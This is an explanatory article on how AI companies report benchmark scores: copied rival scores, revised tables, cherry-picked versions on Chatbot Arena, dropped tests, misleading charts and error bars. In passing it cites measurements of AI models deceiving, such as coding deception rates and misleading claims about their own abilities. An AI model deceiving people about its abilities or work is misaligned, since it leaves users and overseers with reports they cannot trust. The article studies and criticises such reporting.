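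Google and Meta both disclose where they got their rivals' scores. Marie reports that Google's methodology page for Gemini 3.8 Flash lists rivals' self-reported scores as the default source, as the page for Gemini 3.5 Flash did. For DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, Google used public leaderboards. It took Opus 5's score of 75.4% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1. Marie also reports that Meta's page lists three possible sources for rivals' scores: Meta's own tests, official leaderboards and the developers' disclosures.

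OpenAI explains less, so Marie looked for matching numbers. In the version of the Astra table that Marie used, the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row had the same four scores as Anthropic's table (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3), plus Google's 19.1 for Gemini. The three Claude scores on Humanity's Last Exam also matched Anthropic's to the decimal. Independent reruns would almost never match so exactly, so OpenAI must have copied these scores or used the same source as Anthropic.

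When companies copy scores from each other, a single score can appear in several announcements and look as if several testers had confirmed it. Differences between tables are more informative than matching scores.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
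| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

On OSWorld, OpenAI used the official settings and a subset that works without internet access, which may explain part of the gap. On AutomationBench, the office-work test, the same two models score roughly twice as high in Meta's table as in Anthropic's. Since the models are the same, Marie thinks the cause must be some combination of the benchmark's version, the harness, tools, time and token budgets, and scoring.

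Which model scores higher in a table can depend on the source of a competitor's score. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench and leads Opus 5 by 14.5 points, based on the 26.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. If OpenAI had used the 50.3% that Meta reported for Opus 5, Astra would trail by 8.9 points. Both Opus 5 scores were public, under the same benchmark name.

Benchmarks for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, are especially vulnerable to this because the harness is involved in every step. It can even determine whether a crashed computer counts as a failure. Marie cites an older experiment in which the makers of a programming harness called SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

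OpenAI discloses other small differences of this sort in its footnotes. On the programming test FrontierCode, Astra got an extra message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it based the message on similar instructions in Codex and didn't tune it for the test. Astra still finished slightly behind Fable 5, so the message didn't change which of the two ranked higher. On the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models. It says this had little effect because the models are so fast. That may well be true, but readers can't check it without a score from a run with the limit.

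OpenAI was more careful in its test of safe computer use. It ran its own models and Anthropic's through the same generic harness, turned off the extra protections that its customers normally get, and warned that the companies' safeguards and computer tools still differed in some ways.

### What OpenAI changed after publication

A published table can also change. OpenAI first published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. New York time on 3 September, withdrew it and published it again later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed between the two versions, and that some changed again the next day. Copies from 5 and 10 September show the table after those changes.

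| Score | 3 Sept, first copy | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept, evening | 5 Sept | 10 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
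| New Chrome hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

(The hallucination test measures how often a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, and FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard mathematics problems.)

On launch evening, the post showed Astra leading Fable 5.1 by almost 20 points in mathematics, twice the lead in the first copy. It also showed Astra's hallucination rate as less than a quarter of Sol's, compared with about a third in the other copies.

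OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of what the available models can do. It reconsidered Sol's 11.5% on the Chrome test because that score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Differences between tested and released models had also caused trouble in 2025, when Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

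Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which here means running a test again under different conditions to get a better score. They also complained that OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't tell whether a move from 4.2% to 2% is noise. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model and the test setup often still change in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

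The later copies are evidence against the idea that OpenAI was quietly improving Astra's position. By 5 September, OpenAI had undone the changes that made Astra look much better. Of the changes it kept, one raised Astra's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score by 0.2 points, and several others favoured Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. The two scores that Marie had traced to Anthropic's Terminal-Bench row rose from 42.0% to 44.5% and from 52.3% to 52.6%. Between 5 and 10 September, Fable 5's FrontierMath score also rose, from 87.8% to 90.2%.

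The revisions look more like the result of a rushed launch than a plan. But OpenAI didn't list them in the post, so anyone who quoted the table on the first evening was left with numbers that are no longer in it. OpenAI never changed the ARC-AGI-3 row in these copies, although that row most needed correcting.

### How often developers rerun their rivals

Four launches in one week can't show how common copying is. The best count so far is in *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Türkoğlu used the documentation for models in a popular software library run by the company Hugging Face to find 64 suitable reports, then drew 40 at random, spread over 2020 to 2026.

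Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded every report and had to support each answer with an exact quotation and a page number. A script then checked that each quotation was there. A third model, Grok 4.7 from xAI, settled the disagreements.

In only 8 of the 40 reports did the developers rerun all the comparison models under one setup. One of the eight is the report on Mistral 7B, whose developers tested every rival with their own software. In 22 reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other publications. Türkoğlu's table of codings shows that in half of the 40, developers reran some models and copied scores for others. Such a mixture is harder to interpret than a table of only copied scores, unless the developer marks which scores were copied. Only 8 reports include any evaluation by a third party.

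Türkoğlu also looked at what developers claim is new about their models. A developer often changes the architecture, the data and the length of training all at once, so if the finished model beats its predecessor, nobody can tell which change helped. To find out, the developer has to train the model with and without the new part, keeping its size and data the same. Developers made 73 claims of novelty in architecture or training across 28 of the reports. They backed 19 of these claims (26%) with a test of this kind and 20 with a comparison in which other things changed too, and they gave no comparison for the remaining 34.

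These untested claims may still be true, but Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which Narang and colleagues tried many proposed improvements to the standard architecture in the same software and found that most brought no gain. Counting by claim also makes some years look worse than they were. For example, nine of the 27 claims from 2025 come from the report on one model, LongCat-Flash, and none of the nine had a controlled test. Of the 28 reports, 11 properly tested at least one of their claims and 4 tested all of them.

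Developers often left out basic facts about training. They gave the amount of training text in 29 reports and the computation used in 12, but described the data mixture well enough to rebuild it in only 2. Only the report on a model called OLMoE gave all three. Only four reports, all from before 2024, mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, so readers usually can't tell how much of a small lead is luck.

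No human has checked the coding. The two models agreed fairly well on whether a developer had rerun rival models or copied their scores, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.73 (kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The kappa for the data mixture was only 0.30, so the count of 2 is uncertain. The sample excludes every model whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, and these are probably the worst documented. It also contains no closed models, so the 8 in 40 may not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini, though the September tables suggest that those companies also copy many scores.

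### Copy the score or run the test again?

Copying a rival's reported scores can be reasonable, because a developer knows best how to run its own model. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 shows how badly a model can do in a setup that doesn't suit it. ARC Prize had no interest in making Sol look weak, but a competitor does, or at least has little reason to spend a week finding the settings that make a rival look strong. Marie thinks copying can be better than rerunning the test if the company names the source and the test conditions really are the same. The problem arises when a company runs a fresh test of its new model in the best configuration but uses whatever scores are available for its rivals.

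Reruns can also fail because outsiders don't get the same model that its developer uses. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent about 8% of the company's tasks to an older model. The company counted the older model's answers in Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Nearly every biology and cybersecurity question led to a refusal, so a competitor's rerun would be of little use in those fields.

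Rerunning every model is the only way to guarantee that they all get the same tasks, harness and limits, and it leaves records that others can inspect. Reruns can be expensive for a small tester. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 for a single run, and each of its twelve runs of Astra cost more than that. For a company of OpenAI's size, this is a minor expense. Rerun scores aren't exact, though. OpenAI's own rerun scores on HealthBench Professional changed by almost two points within days of publication.

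A company that wants to be fair could print both the score its rival reported and the score from a rerun in a shared harness. If the two are close, the reader can trust either. If they are as far apart as 26.9% and 50.3%, the reader knows not to draw conclusions from that row until someone explains the difference.

OpenAI didn't need to run its own tests for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize had already tested all three models with its standard harness. Astra scored 62.7%, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. If OpenAI had used those scores, Astra's would still have been about twice that of Opus 5 and eight times that of Sol.

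## How do companies choose which benchmarks and results to show?

Even if a company tested every model it compares under identical conditions, it would still have to choose which benchmarks to report, and it probably runs many more than it publishes. It can also build several versions of a model and publish only the best version's score. Either choice can make a model look better than it is, even if every published number is correct.

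### What eleven developers showed in 2025

Baack and colleagues read the announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025 and recorded every benchmark in them. They left out model cards and research papers because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public. Of the 139 releases, 112 came with at least one benchmark, and they used 231 benchmarks in total.

Most of these benchmarks are little help in comparing companies, because 146 of them (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appear in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, appears in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appears in 16.0%.

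These percentages give a benchmark from one obscure release the same weight as one that appears in dozens of tables. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of software design, includes a newer count that shows how much this matters. It covers the public coding benchmarks in 39 releases by six developers.

| | Baack and colleagues, all fields | SLR-Eval, coding only |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 |
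| Benchmarks | 231 | 26 |
| Used by one developer only | 146 (63%) | 14 (54%) |
| In one release only | 89 (39%) | 8 (31%) |
| Most common benchmark | AIME 2025, 47% of announcements | Terminal-Bench, 34 of 39 releases |

The 14 benchmarks that only one developer reported make up more than half of the coding list but only 17% of the appearances. Four benchmarks account for about half of all appearances, so someone comparing coding models will usually find a few in common. But the list counts all versions of a benchmark as one and leaves out companies' internal tests, so the real overlap is smaller than it looks.

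Companies also disagree about what a shared benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who looks only at the category headings could count the same result as evidence of two different abilities.

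The headings can also be much broader than the tests. About three quarters of the announcements included at least one of five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. One of them, GPQA Diamond, contains only chemistry, physics and biology questions, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Companies also seem willing to report benchmarks with known errors. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that benchmark's mentions in the survey came after this estimate.

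None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias, so someone who read only the announcements saw no safety benchmarks. The companies may still have run safety tests, because they usually put such results in their model cards, which the survey excluded. OpenAI, at least, has since added some to its announcements, with six rows on alignment in its GPT-6 Astra table.

The survey has other limits. It covers one year, so it can't show a trend across years, and one author did the categorizing, although the other two reviewed it. More importantly, Baack and colleagues counted mentions, not wins and losses, so their figures show how freely companies choose their tests but not whether they choose the ones their own models do best on.

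### Benchmarks made by the company under test

Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 were wholly or partly created by a developer that used them to test its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. More than half of the 36 date from 2025, so the practice seems to be growing. Academics also make up a shrinking share of benchmark authors. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, 64.5% of authors worked in industry and 27.9% in academia.

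A company that writes its own test knows what its model is good at and can choose tasks that suit the model, even without intending to cheat. If it keeps the tasks private, rivals can't practise on them or check the score. But privacy is also the main argument for such tests, because models learn from text on the internet, where public questions and answers tend to end up. OpenAI gives this as its reason for investing in tests that experts write in private.

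Tests made by one company can also become widely used by others. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in 2024, and it was the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 survey. Rivals could run it themselves, so OpenAI's authorship did little harm.

A company's involvement in a benchmark is a bigger problem when it is hidden. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critical paper on AI evaluation, describes how OpenAI advertised a high score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when it launched its o3 model in late 2024. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had agreed with its makers to keep the partnership secret until the launch. It had also agreed not to train its model on the problems, but only verbally. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of the first reports couldn't have known to ask whether it had.

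### How much a company can gain by choosing

Suppose a company runs its own model and an equally good one on 20 tests. On each test, the difference between their scores is due to chance, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The company publishes only the results of the eight tests on which its model did best relative to the other.

On average, the leads on those eight tests will be 3.7, 2.8, 2.3, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 points. Their mean is about 1.9 points, although the true difference is zero. The twelve unpublished results show an average deficit of about 1.2 points. The model has an 87% chance of winning at least eight of the 20 tests, which would let the company publish a table with no losses. A model that was really one point worse than its rival would still appear to lead by about 0.9 points.

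The example assumes that the 20 results are independent. Real tests overlap, so a model that does well on one coding test tends to do well on the next, and a company gains less by choosing among similar tests. The size of the effect also depends on how many tests the company ran, which companies rarely disclose.

A company can gain in the same way by choosing among versions of a model. Suppose it enters several identical copies on a public leaderboard and publishes only the highest rating. Each copy's rating has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points.

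| Identical copies entered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best rating, in points | 0 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 20 | 22 |

Most of the gain in the best rating comes from the first few identical copies. With 27 copies, the best rating is about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. Meta tested 27 versions of its models on a well-known leaderboard in early 2025, though these were presumably not identical.

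### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4 Maverick

The leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operator, now called Arena, was then called LMArena. Visitors type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes it as one of the most influential leaderboards, with billions of dollars of investment at stake.

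The Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of the votes is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win about 53% of the votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The method accounts for opponents' strength, so not every pair of models has to be compared directly. It also assumes that the results are an unbiased sample, which is no longer true if a company can discard its unlucky entries.

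In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. In the launch text, which Willison quotes, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Meta in second place, but the version people could download was different. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked version to please human voters.

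LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* (2025) reports that the ranked version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. It ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

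heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the version's name. Meta told journalists that it had been testing a chat-optimised version. But it didn't warn readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which would mean that no single model produced all the published scores.

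### The dispute over private testing

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the Arena that covered 243 models and two million votes. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the Arena was showing one of those models to voters too rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and withdraw them without publishing the scores. It identified 27 such models from Meta and ten from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 if models on the separate image leaderboard are included.

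To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The paper also reports a simulation of the practice, which showed that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker one gets several attempts. The size of the effect is doubtful because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. More attempts can't halve the gain if everything else is equal.

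LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the simulation on other grounds. The simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, and LMArena says the researchers chose the amount of variation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. It also denies favouring anyone, saying that any company could test several versions and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

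LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, since the margins of error were about 20 points either way. But a company that can publish the higher-scoring copy still moves up four places without improving the model. New votes reduce the excess in its score, by about half if the model collects as many votes after release as it did during testing.

Even with fresh votes, companies still gain an advantage by picking the version that voters happen to like. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the Arena helps companies find their best models. But the Arena does that only if the model voters prefer is also the most useful one, and the ranked version of Maverick is a reason to doubt that.

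Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but training that raises a model's ArenaHard score may not raise its Arena score by as much.

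The dispute over who gets the Arena's data is partly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models received 40.9%, but it included open-weight models. Adding the researchers' own figure for open-weight models, 29.7%, brings their total to 38.6%.

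Willison was disappointed that LMArena avoided the question of cherry-picking in its first replies. He wanted a footnote for each top model stating how many versions the company tested and what the other versions scored.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mentions only releasing "a fraction of the data". If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To get a score for a model that is available early on the site, a company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the score if the two models differ, so it would have removed Maverick's.

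Companies may still test several versions in private and withdraw those that score lower. Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many versions a company can test at once, such as three. The policy includes neither, and it doesn't require Willison's footnote. Even a limit of three would leave an average excess of about 8 points in the example above, so publishing the withdrawn scores would help more.

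### Tests that companies dropped

Companies can have honest reasons to change the tests they report, since a benchmark hardly separates the leading models once they all score above 90% on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The paper treats such gaps as often deliberate and not as evidence of poor performance, but warns that cost or market positioning may also play a part. Even if the omissions are well meant, developers of Indian models can no longer compare their models with the leaders on these two tests, where the Indian models have their strongest results.

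New abilities also need new tests. All twelve strategic planning benchmarks in the 2025 survey were published that year, because companies had only recently begun to sell models that carry out long tasks. A company that sells to programmers also has good reason to show different results from one that sells to hospitals.

The best-documented case of a dropped test is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which was its own. Engineers had examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those examined. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI also found that its own, Anthropic's and Google's models could recite parts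 of the solutions from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor.

Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this test too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since a leaked test can make rivals, especially open-source ones, look better. But OpenAI's evidence is unusually specific, and the company rejected a test it had made and then one it had recommended.

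An outside audit supports the general complaint, but not OpenAI's numbers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing faulty tasks changed the ranking of models, so replacing a bad test can legitimately change which model leads. But the audit found major faults in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had found about 82. The audit covered task definitions but not models' attempts at the tasks, so it may have missed some faults.

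According to *SLR-Eval*, the best result on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. If about 82 tasks were close to impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers, such a model should score no higher than about 84%. Either the newer models have memorized the answers or guess the hidden requirements, or OpenAI overestimated the faults in the tasks.

Not all the other companies followed OpenAI. SWE-bench Verified appears in 16 of the 39 releases in the coding list, from five of the six developers, and SWE-bench Pro appears in 20, from all six. The list isn't broken down by month, and some of the 16 probably came before OpenAI's announcement.

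### Evidence for and against flattering selection

A company's stated reason for dropping a test is more convincing if the company applies it whether its model leads or trails. Researchers could check this by recording each company's rank on a benchmark in the last release that included it. If companies mostly drop tests they trail on, they are probably choosing results that make their models look better, but if they drop tests they lead on just as often, the tests probably became outdated. Neither Baack and colleagues nor *SLR-Eval* recorded these ranks, so the existing counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

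A company that announces its benchmarks before it has results can't choose them based on those results. When a company replaces a benchmark, it could report scores on both the old and new versions for one release so that readers can see whether the switch changed the models' ranking.

Outsiders can run the missing tests if the tests are public and the model is available. If a model leads by 2 points on the reported tests and by about as much on the omitted ones, there is no cause for suspicion. In the example with 20 tests, the lead would disappear. Outsiders can't check private tests or unreleased versions this way, and only the company or the leaderboard can disclose how many results it left out.

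## Do the charts and headline claims match the numbers?

A company can make the same two scores look close or far apart by changing where a chart's axis starts. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions in OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. In a bar chart with an axis from 0 to 100, Astra's bar would be less than 1% taller than Gemini's. If the axis started at 95, it would be more than three times as tall. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, criticises truncated axes for making small gains look like breakthroughs. But on a full axis, models with scores near the top look almost the same.

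Highlighting the best scores can exaggerate small leads, much as a cut axis does. If a company bolds the best score in each row, a lead of 0.7 points gets the same emphasis as a lead of 30.

A company can also count mistakes instead of correct answers. Astra gets 4.0% of the questions wrong and Gemini 4.7%, so Astra makes 15% fewer mistakes. This is a fair description, and perhaps more useful to somebody who relies on the answers, but readers need the rates as well as the ratio. The text of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) claims that when GPT-5 reasons before answering, its responses are about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of an older model, o3. Without the rates, this could mean a fall from 20% to 4% or from 2% to 0.4%. OpenAI does give both rates for deception, 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5. The same change would sound much less impressive as a rise in honest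 responses from 95.2% to 97.9%.

Readers also need to know whether higher or lower scores are better. OpenAI marks five of the six alignment rows in the Astra table "lower is better". The sixth, Impossible ExploitGym, shows 100.0% without that label. The score presumably means that Astra always stayed within its limits, but someone reading down the column could take it for a complete failure. Anthropic did better with its chart of prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. According to Willison, the axis runs from 0 to 100 and the subtitle includes "lower is better".

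### How large is the margin of error?

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly how far the score is likely to be from the one the model would get on a very large set of similar questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions:

- Astra: √(0.960 × 0.040 / 198) = 0.0139, or 1.4 points
- Gemini 3.8 Flash: √(0.953 × 0.047 / 198) = 0.0150, or 1.5 points
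- The difference, if the two results are independent: √(0.0139² + 0.0150²) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

Astra's 0.7-point lead over Gemini is about a third of the standard error of the difference. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a Gemini lead of 3.3 points to an Astra lead of 4.7.

The same formula gives very different margins for other tests.

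| Test and model | Questions or tasks | Score | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Chrome hacking test, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 39.0% | 10.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 2.0 |
| MMLU, Claude 3 Opus | about 16,000 | 86.8% | 0.3 |

The formula is only a rough guide for a test with 20 tasks. Still, even a test that small can reveal a large gap: Astra leads its predecessor by 33.5 points on the Chrome test, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. On MMLU, Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by 0.4 points, only about one standard error even with 16,000 questions. Chan would ignore a gap that small even if it were statistically clear, because benchmark scores don't track usefulness closely enough for differences under 1% to matter.

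These calculations ignore that both models answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap hardly changes. The gap depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If only model A is right on *b* questions and only model B is right on *c*, A's lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

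Suppose Astra fails 8 questions in a single run and Gemini fails 9, so Astra leads by one question, or 0.5 points. The standard error of that lead depends on how many questions both models fail.

| Both wrong | Only Astra right | Only Gemini right | Standard error of the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A paired comparison can detect smaller differences than an unpaired one, but it can't show that a lead of one question is statistically significant. Even if the same model wins every question on which the two differ, there must be at least six such questions to pass the usual 5% test, because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time and six about 3%. On GPQA Diamond, any lead of less than 3 points in a single run fails this test. A paired comparison also requires both models' results on each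 question, and a company that copies a rival's score usually has only the total.

Companies can reduce some of the noise by averaging several runs, and the developers in the GPQA row probably did. Gemini's 95.3% is about 188.7 correct answers out of 198, and a single run can only give a whole number. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes the variation between runs to the random sampling of a model's words, the hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure.

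Averaging runs doesn't remove the error that comes from having only 198 questions. If a hypothetical model always answers 184 of them correctly, always fails 2 and has an even chance on the other 12, luck on those 12 moves the score of a single run by about 0.9 points. Averaging ten runs cuts this to 0.3, but the full standard error only falls from 1.4 to 1.1 points, and more runs would barely reduce it further. The remaining error matters to someone who wants to know which model is better at science, though not to someone who cares only about these 198 questions. Averaging also doesn't correct wrong answer keys or unequal test conditions.

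*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on changing test methods, criticises Anthropic for alternating between averages of 5 and 10 runs on GPQA. In the example above, that difference would change the standard error by less than a tenth of a point. The essay's more serious complaint is that, on the AIME mathematics test, OpenAI scored one model by majority vote over 64 answers and its successor over 8. Majority voting can raise the score itself, so the two results measure different things.

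### Error bars that look too short

Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that even companies that draw error bars usually draw them too short. The bars typically extend one standard error each way, which captures the true value only about 68% of the time. People tend to assume the true value is almost certainly inside them. A 95% interval is about twice as wide.

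In the GPQA row, Claude Fable 5 scores 92.6%. Its 95% interval, from 89.0 to 96.2, overlaps considerably with Astra's, from 93.3 to 98.7. Bars of one standard error would make Astra look like the clear winner because they wouldn't overlap, running from 90.7 to 94.5 for Fable 5 and from 94.6 to 97.4 for Astra. If the results were independent, two equally good models would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Comparing the models question by question and using repeated runs could make the evidence stronger, so Astra's lead may well be real.

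Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, either. Arawjo points out that when two 95% bars just touch, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A company could avoid both mistakes by publishing the difference between the models with a confidence interval for that difference.

Arawjo also complains that error bars are poorly labelled. Anthropic described some recent ones as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", a method that recalculates a score from many random resamples, but didn't say whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The only report Arawjo found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its bars were almost too faint to see. Research papers set a poor example too, since only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers in a review Arawjo cites included any statistical test.

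Companies can mention uncertainty for some results but not others. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a slight drop in election integrity results as "within the margin of error". The same sentence reports that the model was "slightly more even-handed on political prompts", but doesn't mention a margin of error for that result.

A statistical test can also hide a result. Chan criticises an OpenAI experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan the creation of a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the work into five stages, and experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five. According to Chan, the combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI tested each stage separately against a threshold five times stricter, a standard correction for testing several unrelated hypotheses, and reported no significant effect. Chan's objection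 is convincing because an attacker would have to complete every stage, so the combined improvement matters.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 included a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for o3's 69.1% was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o's 30.8%. The bar for a second GPT-5 score, 52.8%, was taller than both. The scores were labeled correctly, but the incorrect bar heights greatly exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3.

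A chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch video gave GPT-5 a coding deception rate of 50.0% and o3 a rate of 47.4%, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI's website later gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%, which fits the bar in the video.

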